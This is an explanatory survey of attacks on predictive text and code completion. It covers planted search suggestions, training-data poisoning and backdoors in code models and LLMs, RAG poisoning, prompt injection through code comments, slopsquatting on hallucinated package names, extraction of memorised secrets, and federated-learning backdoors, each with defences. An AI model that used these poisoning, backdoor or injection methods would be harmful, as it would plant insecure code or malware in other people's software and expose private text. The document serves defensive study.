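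Harmful suggestions can also hurt businesses. In a Japanese survey reported by ASCII's *「やばい」「危険」で即離脱！* (2026), 46.8% of respondents said they would turn away from a company or product if they saw suggestions such as "dangerous" beside its name, or if they felt any unease about it. About 40% said they would still feel uneasy after clicking such a suggestion and finding no clear basis for it. ASCII doesn't say who conducted the survey, and stated intentions are weak evidence of what people do. But if even some customers react this way, rivals have a reason to plant negative suggestions and companies have a reason to pay to bury them.

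### Countermeasures and cases from 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no newer measurement of how common planted suggestions are. The results from 2017 are too old to show how well today's search engines resist manipulation.

Microsoft says Bing uses automatic and manual measures, some preventive and some reactive, to keep harmful or misleading suggestions away from users. Google lets people report predictions that break its rules, but warns that it might not remove them. When it does remove a prediction, it also removes close variants, which should make it harder for an attacker to return with slightly different wording. Google's filter for predictions that are unlikely to lead to reliable pages uses an idea similar to the 2018 detector's, and might block suggestions for some obscure products. But the companies don't say in these public explanations how many planted phrases they catch or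 miss.

Wang and colleagues recommended that search engines check their records for repeated wording. For example, the researchers had found 1,446 manipulated suggestions that ended with "by" and a web address. They also suggested demoting phrases that lead to many similar, low-quality pages.

In South Korea, an outside committee reviews the search terms that the search company Naver withholds from display. Its review of the terms withheld in 2024, KISO's *네이버 ‘노출제외 검색어’에 대한 검증보고서* (2025), appeared in November 2025. Such a review can help people judge whether a company removes too much, but it cannot show which planted phrases the company missed, because it covers only withheld terms.

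Recent scams have put false contact details in other parts of search. Malwarebytes' *Scammers hijack websites of Bank of America, Netflix, Microsoft, and more* (2025) describes how scammers made fake phone numbers appear on the real websites of large companies. Netflix's search page, for example, displayed any text that a link put in its search field, so a scammer's link could open the real site and show a false number.

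The Points Guy's *The surprising new way scammers are fooling Google and cheating travelers* (2026) found fake airline and hotel numbers in Google's results and AI-written answers. The scammers had hacked the websites of universities, charities and government bodies and added files containing the numbers. One traveller who called one of the numbers approved a $4,500 charge, which American Express stopped. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers* describes another case, in which Google's AI Mode took a false number for Swiss International Air Lines from a fertility clinic's hacked website.

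None of these reports describes a false phone number inside an autocomplete suggestion, and there seems to be no documented case of one from 2025 or 2026. The nearest example is in *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam* (Ovide, 2024), which reports apparent impostors of customer service for Delta and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase under "People also ask", a list of related questions in Google's search results.

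## Making code completion suggest insecure code

The language models that suggest lines or whole functions in code editors learn largely from code published on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can upload a project. An attacker who wants to make other people's software insecure can publish insecure examples there and hope that a model's developers collect them. The insecure code that results from this kind of poisoning ends up in other people's programs and can stay there after the developers have replaced the model.

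Suppose programmers chose an encryption method in 100 places in the training code, and five of them used the same insecure method. A model that predicts by counting would give that method a probability of 5%. If an attacker adds 200 insecure examples, the probability rises to 205/300, or about 68%, and the insecure method becomes the top suggestion. The attacker's examples only have to outnumber the other examples of that choice, which may be a tiny part of the training code. Neural models also learn from such frequencies, though less directly.

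### Three insecure choices

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, tried to make completion models recommend three insecure choices:

- ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the data remain visible.
- SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. Someone who intercepts the connection can exploit its flaws to steal login details.
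- Too few rounds of calculation when turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password quicker to guess. The researchers took 1,000 rounds as the minimum.

Programmers already made these mistakes without help, so the suggestions would not look strange. SSLv3 also resembles "SSLv23", a common Python setting that, despite its name, excludes SSLv3 and selects newer protocols.

The researchers attacked two models they had trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One was based on GPT-2, and the other copied Pythia, a design that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. For each insecure choice, they inserted a line containing it into each of 800 ordinary code files. Some attacks also needed files with harmless examples, so the total ranged from 800 to 2,400 files, or 6,000 in one variant.

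Schuster and colleagues don't say what share of the training data they poisoned. The larger repositories in their test set had an average of 94 files. If the training repositories had the same average, 800 poisoned files would be about 0.3% of the total. The researchers put all three general attacks into one model, which by their method took about 4,000 poisoned files, or about 1.5% under the same assumption.

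The table shows how often the insecure choice was the model's top suggestion, and the average probability the model gave it, before and after this poisoning.

| Model | Insecure choice | Top suggestion | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 0% → 100% | 7.8% → 88.2% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 21.4% → 60.9% |
| GPT-2 | Too few rounds | 0.6% → 77.4% | 8.0% → 24.5% |
| Pythia | ECB | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
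| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0% → 39.5% | 0% → 36.9% |

Pythia never ranked ECB first, but ECB appeared among its top five suggestions 92% of the time, up from 73%. Both models remained as accurate as before on other code, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

These results may overstate the danger to a model with far more training data. Only 2% of the training repositories, or about 56, contained code that chose a mode for AES, a widely used encryption method. The 800 insecure examples may well have outnumbered the genuine ones, and a larger collection would contain more genuine examples to offset them.

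The researchers also put their files directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would need the model's developers to collect them. Developers often choose repositories by their number of stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. About 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python, and several websites claimed to sell stars.

### Attacking one project

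A general attack changes the suggestions for everyone, so somebody is more likely to notice. Schuster and colleagues also designed attacks that target a single project or company without needing access to the victim's editor. The attacker looks for text that appears in most of the target's files but rarely elsewhere, such as a copyright notice. The attacker then writes poisoned examples that pair that text with the insecure choice, and adds examples without the text that contain a secure choice.

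When the researchers poisoned the GPT-2 model's training data in this way, ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of tests on the targeted projects, but also in 22% of tests on other projects. The attack was more precise when they instead fine-tuned the finished model, giving it a further, shorter round of training on a smaller dataset. ECB was then the top suggestion in 73.6% of tests on the targeted projects and 0.3% of tests on others.

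An attacker who fine-tunes the model needs much more access than one who publishes code, such as control of an editor plug-in that contains the model or a server on which a company trains it. Attackers can also poison the examples a developer collects for fine-tuning, without changing the model directly. These collections are smaller than those used for pretraining, the first stage of training, so the same number of poisoned files makes up a larger share.

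### Early attempts to find poisoned code

Schuster and colleagues tested two methods for detecting poisoned examples by their effect on the model's internal calculations. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by letting both methods use some of the attacker's files. Even so, against the general ECB attack on GPT-2, one method flagged 86% of the poisoned examples and 81% of the clean ones. The best result came from the other method, which flagged all the poisoned examples in a targeted SSLv3 attack on Pythia but also flagged 18% of the clean ones.

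Removing unusually large repositories would not work well either. If the attacker kept the 800 files together, they would make one of the largest repositories in the collection, but removing every repository at least that large would discard about 42% of the training code. The attacker could also avoid the filter by spreading the files over many accounts.

A repair method called fine-pruning was more successful. It removes the parts of the network that are least active on clean code, then trains the model further on code the defender trusts. This stopped the GPT-2 model from putting ECB first, but it also reduced how often the correct code was among the model's top five suggestions, from 92.6% to 90.5%. For Pythia, the drop was about seven percentage points. A company using fine-pruning would lose this accuracy even if nobody had poisoned its model, and it would need a clean, representative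 collection of code.

### Hiding the examples from scanners

Ordinary security scanners can recognise the insecure code in the first attack's poisoned files. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) recreated a version of the attack and found every poisoned file with an existing scanner rule. It then tested two ways of hiding the insecure code.

The first method, Covert, puts the insecure code in comments and documentation. Scanners usually ignore this text because computers don't run it, but completion models learn from it. A defender could still find the insecure line by searching all the text, so the second method, TrojanPuzzle, leaves out a revealing part of the line. The poisoned examples teach the model to copy a word from one place in a file to another. In real code, the missing word often appears earlier in the file, so the model copies it and completes the insecure line.

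The researchers poisoned 0.2% of the data used to fine-tune a model with 350 million parameters. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of the model's suggestions was insecure.

| Attack | 10 suggestions per prompt | 50 suggestions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openly insecure code | 41.9% | 56.9% |
| Covert | 41.3% | 54.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% |

This measure favors the attacker, since a programmer may see only one suggestion. If every suggestion had an independent 5% chance of being insecure, about 40% of prompts would produce an insecure one within ten tries and 92% within fifty. The actual rates at fifty tries were much lower, which suggests that the attack worked reliably on some prompts and rarely on others.

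TrojanPuzzle hides the insecure code only during training. The model's suggestion contains the whole insecure line, so a programmer who scans the finished program can still catch it. The CodeBreaker attack, described in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), uses GPT-4 to rewrite vulnerable code until both traditional scanners and detectors based on language models miss the flaw. The code completion model then learns to suggest the disguised version, which the programmer's scanner may also miss.

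### How many documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the model's size. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data.

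Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. They made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, which had learned from over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

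The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. In a separate test, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and this backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean data.

None of these experiments tested insecure code, and the figure of 250 may not apply to it. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger phrase, so the attacker's examples of it have few competing examples. A general attack on encryption choices competes with every secure choice that programmers have published, and a larger collection contains more of them. An attacker could avoid this problem by using a rare trigger, but the insecure suggestion would then reach only programmers whose files contained the trigger.

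*Poison with Style* (2026) tests a possible compromise, in which the trigger is a way of formatting code. Some programmers will use that formatting without knowing it is the trigger. A defence called SVEN, which steers a model towards secure code, cut the attack's success rate to about 20%. But the share of the model's code that would compile into a working program fell from 99% to 53%, and the researchers attribute most of the apparent protection to this damage. Another defence, BEEAR, did poorly because code with and without the trigger differed only in its layout. Further training on clean code in many popular styles did not remove the backdoor either.

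### Misleading an assistant without training it

Many coding assistants now search a collection of code or documents before they write, and use what they find as a guide. An attacker who can add a file to that collection can influence the assistant's suggestions without waiting for anyone to train a model. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) planted 85 vulnerable examples, and the search placed 84 of them among its top three results. A defence called CodeGuarder gave the assistant security advice, but 60 of its 85 answers were still vulnerable. In some answers, the assistant acknowledged the security problem or added a superficial check but kept the flaw.

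Comments in a programmer's own files can have a similar effect if somebody else wrote them. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a model refused a direct request to let users change settings reserved for administrators, but carried out the same request when it appeared as a "to do" note in unfinished code. This is prompt injection, since the note acts as an instruction. The tests covered only open-weight models (which anyone can download) working on their own, so they don't show how a commercial product with further safeguards would respond.

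### Checking training data and suggested code

Developers can make poisoning harder by recording where each training file came from and limiting how much any one account can contribute. As with email reports, an attacker can respond by opening more accounts. After an attack, the records also help developers trace a bad suggestion to its source, which *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) calls forensic attribution. Aghakhani and colleagues add that anyone filtering training data must examine comments and documentation as well as working code.

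Scanning the finished program is useful even when nobody has poisoned the model, because models also learn insecure patterns from code written by honest programmers. A company can forbid ECB and SSLv3 in all its software, whether a programmer or a model suggested them. Such rules work well against known bad choices but are weaker against disguised flaws or logic errors. In the experiments with misleading comments, scanners that checked the model's output reduced the number of vulnerable completions but still missed a substantial fraction.

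Human review is less dependable if programmers trust the assistant. Aghakhani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with access to a code-suggestion model wrote code with more security flaws than people without one. Reviewers can give extra attention to code that handles encryption, passwords or permissions, where one short suggestion can do the most harm.

### Package names that don't exist

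Attackers can also exploit a model's unintended mistakes. Programmers download packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. Since almost anyone can publish on these registries, an attacker can register the invented name, upload malicious code and wait for the model to recommend it to someone else. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, a name that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

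This attack doesn't require poisoning. The attacker asks the model the kinds of questions its users ask and notes which package names in its answers are missing from the registry.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, measured how often models name packages that do not exist. The study used 16 models to produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of about 2.23 million packages the models named, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist, according to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026). These included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

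These rates are the share of named packages that were invented, so they don't give the chance that a given answer contains one. The researchers also counted packages that a model listed when they asked what the code needed or what else might help. But they counted any name in the registry as real, even if it belonged to an unrelated package, so they missed some mistakes.

An invented name is most useful to an attacker if the model keeps recommending it. According to the security company Socket, the researchers tested how often names recurred by taking 500 prompts that had produced invented names and rerunning each ten times. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* reports that 43% of the names came back every time and 58% came back more than once. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), the researchers' shorter account of their work, rounds these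 figures to 45% and 60%. The test used identical prompts, so users who word their questions differently may see the same name less often.

The models in the study date from early 2024. A newer test, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), found that eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Some of the eight were very small, so the figure probably overstates the problem in leading commercial assistants. Wrongly counting modules built into Python as invented packages would have raised the rate to 32.3%.

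Giving the models information about real packages reduced the rate to 11.5%, but a method that changed how they chose each token raised it to 32.3%. Spracklen and colleagues had reduced invented names by over 80% by fine-tuning a model on correct examples, but the model then wrote noticeably worse code. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking names as the model writes, to eliminate invented ones.

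The problem extends beyond Python and JavaScript. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the GitHub addresses one model gave for packages in the Go language did not exist.

### From harmless tests to real malware

The earliest evidence that people install packages invented by AI models came from an experiment by the researcher Bar Lanyado. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that he registered a harmless package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models often gave instead of the correct one. It received 30,000 downloads in three months. Some may have come from automated systems that copy or scan new packages, but Root.cz reports that the Chinese company Alibaba had copied the mistaken installation command into its documentation.

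In a later case, an invented package name spread through copying. In October 2025 a model apparently combined the names of two real packages, "jscodeshift" and "react-codemod", into "react-codeshift". People copied the instructions containing the name, and it reached 237 GitHub repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026). Some of these were instructions for AI agents to install the package. Mynavi News reports that a researcher registered the name to keep attackers from using it, and that downloads followed.

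Criminals appear to have tried the method too. In October 2025, the security company Koi Security described PhantomRaven, a campaign of malicious packages, and linked their names to slopsquatting. *Slopsquatting, guía de seguridad para la cadena de suministro* (Maldonado, 2026) refers to three real attacks in 2026. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) gives a second-hand account of an engineer at the software firm Softjourn whose AI agent recommended a malicious package. The engineer saw that its source code was only a few days old and did not install it.

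A malicious package with a name that a model might invent is good evidence that the attacker meant to exploit model recommendations. To confirm that the method worked, investigators would also need to show that victims installed the package because a model recommended it. Victims may not keep records of what their assistant suggested, so such attacks could be more common than confirmed cases indicate.

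AI agents that install packages themselves remove a person's chance to become suspicious. In July 2026, researchers demonstrated an attack called HalluSquatting, in which popular AI assistants made up names and ran an attacker's code as a result. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a demonstration, not an attack seen in use.

### Controlling which packages people install

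The usual advice, to check that a package exists before installing it, fails once an attacker has registered the name the model invented. The check catches only unregistered names, which would just have caused an error message. Any defence that compares the model's output with a list of everything in the registry has the same weakness.

In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found that all four existed on PyPI. One, "tabula", formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. A programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs "tabula-py" instead. The old package seems harmless, but the example shows that a suggested name can belong to a real package that doesn't do what the programmer needs.

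According to Root.cz, the npm registry rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones. But only 13% of the invented names in the 2025 study resembled misspellings, while 38% combined two real names and 51% were entirely made up. Registries could also check which nonexistent packages people repeatedly try to install, and reserve those names before an attacker takes them.

Companies have more control over what their own staff install, because they can keep an internal collection of approved packages and block everything else. Before approving a package, someone should check who publishes it, how old it is and whether the project's official site links to it. Download counts are a poor guide, since Lanyado's empty package was downloaded 30,000 times.

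Approval should apply to a specific version. The Hacker News reports that in January 2026 an attacker published three versions of a fake spellchecking package with its malicious code switched off, then activated the code in the next one. Spracklen and colleagues recommend recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved file, so that a changed file fails the check. This also helps when attackers take over a genuine package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in one of npm's publishing systems that could have allowed such takeovers.

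Reviewers can easily miss a new package among many other changes. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists — and It's Malicious* (2026) gives the example of a 400-line change that works and passes every automatic test, but includes one line that adds a new package. A company can deal with this by blocking any package that isn't on its approved list until a person has checked it separately. AI agents need the same restriction, applied before installation, because a malicious package can run code while it is being installed.

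## Private text and planted phrases in next-word prediction

The language model behind a phone keyboard or an email program is best trained on what people actually type, much of which is private. An attacker who can query the model may be able to extract someone's messages from it. If users' phones help train the model, an attacker who controls some of them may also be able to plant a phrase for it to suggest.

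### A secret in a small model

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model to predict the next character. When they entered the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number. It did so even though the sentence occurred only once in the training text and the model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to memorize all the news.

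A correct completion doesn't always show that a model has memorised someone's message. A model can complete "see you" with "tomorrow" because the phrase is common. The researchers therefore used canaries, random secrets that a model can't guess from its knowledge of language. They are named after the birds that miners used to warn them of gas.

### Measuring exposure

The researchers choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fill it with random digits. They insert the result into the training data, train the model as usual, and rank every number that could have filled the format by the probability the model gives it. The canary's exposure is

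exposure = log₂ (number of possible secrets) − log₂ (rank of the inserted secret)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the model ranks the inserted number first, the second term is log₂ 1, which is 0, so the exposure is about 29.9 bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates an attacker has to try.

| Rank of the inserted number | Exposure in bits |
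|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

A model that had learned nothing about the canary would be equally likely to rank it in the top or bottom half, so an exposure of about 1 does not indicate memorisation. In the experiment, the inserted number, 281265017, ranked first. The second-ranked number differed by one digit and had only about a fifteenth of the canary's probability.

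Ranking every candidate is slow, so the researchers usually test a sample and fit a curve to the results. This estimate can exceed the true maximum.

### Recovering the secret

Even a top-ranked secret may not appear as a suggestion. In the nine-digit test, the canary began with 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0, so someone who accepted the top suggestion at each step would have got the first digit wrong.

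Carlini and colleagues instead kept a list of partial numbers and repeatedly extended the most probable one. This search found a memorised nine-digit number with about 100,000 queries rather than a billion. It succeeded whenever the estimated exposure was above 33 and failed whenever it was below 31. The search requires the model's probabilities, but a phone keyboard typically shows only a few suggested words.

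The researchers tested real secrets using emails from Enron. They trained a separate model on the mail of each employee who had sent a social security or credit card number. Of ten such secrets, they extracted two card numbers and one social security number. Some of the others were also at risk, since even the least exposed social security number, at 10 bits, would have ranked within about the top million candidates. These conditions favoured the attacker, because each model learned from only a few megabytes of one person's mail.

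### The test on Smart Compose

Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences, learned from the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, inserted phrases of five or seven random words, called canaries, into its training data between 1 and 10,000 times. They assumed the attacker knew the first two and last two words and had to recover the one or three in between.

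The model showed no sign of memorising the rarest canaries. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10, which made the canary roughly 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative. A vocabulary of 30,000 words gives 27 trillion ways to fill three places, so a canary with an exposure of 10 would still rank about 26 billionth, too low for the search to recover it.

The result is reassuring about one model from 2018. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a newer canary study, warns that a secret may still be recoverable with other queries when one set fails to recover it.

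### Why memorisation differs from overfitting

A model overfits when further training improves its predictions on the training text but worsens them on new text. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation starts much earlier, so developers cannot prevent it just by stopping training before the model overfits. In one run, a canary was eight times as likely as a random alternative after a single pass through the data. In another, exposure rose while the model was still improving on new text, peaked when its performance on that text was best, and then fell slightly as the model began to overfit.

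Two standard remedies for overfitting, weight decay and dropout, did not reduce exposure. The canary also still ranked first after the researchers compressed the model by cutting each parameter from 32 bits to 8. The parameters then took up about 0.6 megabytes, compared with 1.7 megabytes for the compressed training text. A model can therefore memorise a rare string even when it doesn't have room for the rest of its training text.

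Training settings affected how much the models memorised. The researchers trained two larger models to almost the same accuracy, but one memorised a canary (a planted phrase) well enough for them to extract it after nine insertions, while the other memorised it much less. Developers can use canaries to find settings that give good predictions with less memorisation.

### Public secrets and private ones

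Much of the later evidence concerns text that was already public. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) cites the extraction of people's names and addresses from GPT-2, which was trained on web pages. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) notes that public code repositories can contain passwords and personal details, which a code model may repeat. Leading models still memorise public text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, after finding that frontier models reproduced the published solutions almost word for word.

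Extracting public data can still do harm. The owner of a leaked password may delete it from GitHub without realising that a model has memorised it, and an address is easier to misuse when a model supplies it on request. But an attacker could have found either one in the original source. The Enron emails were originally private, but a US regulator had published them before the experiment. Extracting a message from a keyboard or email model would reveal something that had never been public. There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an outsider doing this to a widely used product, though companies have little reason to publicise one.

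The results also depend on how researchers count extractions. *The Model's Language Matters* points out that a measure based on exact repetition misses imperfect copies, such as an address with one wrong word. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* describes work that accounts for the randomness in most models' answers. A secret missing from one answer may still appear if the attacker repeats the query.

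Planted phrases (canaries) are more useful for comparing training methods than for estimating the danger to real people. *Unmasking the Secret Code* says its results for regular, artificial codes do not show the absolute risk for natural private records, which are less regular. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) studies attackers who can only query a model, but its researchers had not yet released the source code needed to repeat their tests.

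### Training on phones

Google trains models for its phone keyboard, Gboard, by federated learning, so that it doesn't have to collect what people type. A server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains it further on its own text and returns an update, a list of the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates:

new model = old model + (1/m) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

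Here m is the number of phones in the round, and Δ₁ to Δₘ are their updates. The server repeats this over many rounds with different phones.

The text stays on the phone, but the update can reveal it. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) describes how someone who can read a single update can attack a Gboard-style model. The attacker compares the model's last layer before and after training to find which words the person typed. The updated model tends to predict the next word in the sentences it was just trained on, so the attacker can use its predictions to put the words in order.

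Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a simple version, pairs of phones agree on random numbers that cancel when the server adds up the updates. Suppose one phone's update is 3 and another's is 5. The first adds 40 and sends 43, and the second subtracts 40 and sends −35. The server can work out the total, 8, but neither original value.

### Planting a word in the keyboard

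An attacker who controls a phone can send any model update, regardless of what the owner has typed. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes using such updates to plant a backdoor in a next-word predictor. When an ordinary user typed the start of a chosen sentence, such as "search online using", the model would suggest the planted word, "Bing".

If the attacker trains on the planted sentence and sends a normal update, averaging it with the other phones' updates nearly erases its effect. In an attack called model replacement, the attacker offsets the averaging by sending a much larger update. Suppose a parameter is 0.50, the attacker wants it to be 0.60, and 100 phones take part. An update of +0.10 moves the parameter by only 0.001. An update of +10 moves it by 0.10, provided the other 99 updates roughly cancel out, which they tend to do when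 the model has nearly finished learning.

The researchers simulated 83,293 participants, each with the posts of one Reddit user, and chose 100 per round. After one attacker took part in one round, the model suggested the planted word almost 100% of the time when it saw the trigger, and its accuracy on other text did not change. The backdoor then faded as other participants sent updates, but even a weak backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors triggered by unusual sentence openings lasted longer, probably because fewer participants' text contained those openings and overwrote the planted word.

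In a longer test, an attacker controlling 0.01% of the participants, or about eight, achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. A server choosing at random would select one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds, so the attack relies on a single update having a lasting effect. Poisoning only the text on the phones, without enlarging the updates, required far more participants. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results give 2.5%, or about 2,000. This is much larger than the share of code files that had to be poisoned, because each participant's update is averaged with many honest ones.

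### Clipping large updates

The obvious defence is to limit the size of each update. The server measures an update's length, ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the length exceeds a limit τ, the server multiplies the whole update by τ/‖Δ‖, which is called clipping. In the example, if the attacker's original update was exactly at the limit, the enlarged update is 100 times the limit, and clipping returns it to its original size.

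*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared backdoor attacks and defences on image recognition. When attackers sent enlarged updates in a single round, a fixed visual trigger succeeded 99.4% of the time on a set of everyday images, and clipping reduced the success rate to zero. When attackers sent smaller updates over many rounds, clipping reduced the rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%, and it did not help on handwritten characters.

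In these tests, the attacker controlled 10% of the participants. For a keyboard on a billion phones, that would be 100 million phones. An attacker with few phones depends more on enlarging each update, so clipping may protect a large keyboard better than the figures for repeated attacks suggest.

### How practical are these attacks?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that most research assumed implausibly powerful attackers. Some attacks required compromising 25% of participants, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. The researchers considered 0.01% a realistic upper limit for attackers who fully control phones and 0.1% for those who only change the data on them.

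Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack also used 0.01%, which is within that limit but still amounts to 100,000 of a billion phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest $25 each for cheap devices, so the phones alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to avoid security checks and keep up with changes to Google's software. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. A patient attacker, however, could use fewer phones and wait longer for the server to choose one.

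Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that large federated systems are highly robust even with simple defences. Two of the four researchers worked at Google. The experiments tested attempts to make the whole model less accurate, not backdoors. An attacker can plant a word without noticeably lowering overall accuracy, so the results don't show whether keyboards can resist this kind of attack.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, did include backdoors and found that many attacks became weaker or less stable under realistic conditions. Their main objection is that attackers can't choose when to take part. If a server picks 10 of 100 participants at random, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of having at least four selected in a given round. This is a serious problem for attacks that need several malicious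 participants in the same round, but model replacement needs only one.

Chen and colleagues also left out enlarged updates, because they found that these noticeably reduced the model's normal accuracy and so made the attack easier to detect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found no such loss in their word predictor. Both results may be right for their own tasks, since Chen and colleagues tested images, tables and text classification, but not next-word prediction.

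*CARVY-FL* (2026) still treats backdoors planted by model replacement as its main threat, because they can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged. Laboratory tests of defences can be very small. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) uses 20 participants, up to eight of them malicious, but an attacker could not plausibly control 40% of the phones that use a popular keyboard. There seems to be no public report of anyone using model replacement to plant a word in a working keyboard.

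### Differential privacy

Removing obvious secrets from training text helps, but filters miss unfamiliar formats and typing errors. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, whether or not anyone recognises the record as sensitive. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

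P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, if ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding one person's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The usual method limits each record's effect on the model, then adds enough random noise to hide what remains. In federated learning, a record can be everything one phone contributes.

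Carlini and colleagues tested the method on their small model. The table shows some of their results. Test loss measures errors on new text, so lower is better.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Very little noise | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Moderate noise | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| More noise | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

The researchers could extract the canary after ordinary training but not after differentially private training. Exposure was very low even with an ε of a billion, which gives almost no privacy guarantee. Clipping and a little noise can therefore protect well against this attack without a useful guarantee. A stronger guarantee is still valuable because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Differentially private training was 10 to 100 times slower in the experiments.

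### What Google has published about Gboard

Xu, Zhang and colleagues announced in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees, and that Google would require them for every future neural language model on the keyboard. The researchers had trained and released more than twenty models, two of which also used secure aggregation.

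They state the guarantees in a related form called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which uses a single number, ρ. Its values for Gboard ranged from 0.2 to 2, and lower is stronger. A standard formula converts ρ into ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With δ set at one in ten billion, these values give an ε of about 4.5 to 15.6. At 4.5, one record could make an outcome up to 90 times as likely. At 15.6, the factor is about 6 million, which is a weak formal guarantee. The canary experiments suggest that real leakage is usually much lower than these upper limits, but a user has to rely on tests as well as the guarantee.

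Differential privacy in the finished model protects against people who use the keyboard. It doesn't stop the server from reading individual updates during training unless the phones add enough noise themselves or the system also uses secure aggregation. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) describe Google's effort to combine all three methods. They expect a larger role for trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that hide data even from its operator.

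### The difficulty of inspecting hidden updates

Secure aggregation protects attackers as well as honest users. If the server receives only a total, it can't detect that one update is unusually large or trace a planted word to the phone that sent it. Most of the detectors tested in *BackFed* require access to individual updates. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed did not use secure aggregation. Those platforms could at least try to inspect updates, though the updates might reveal users' text.

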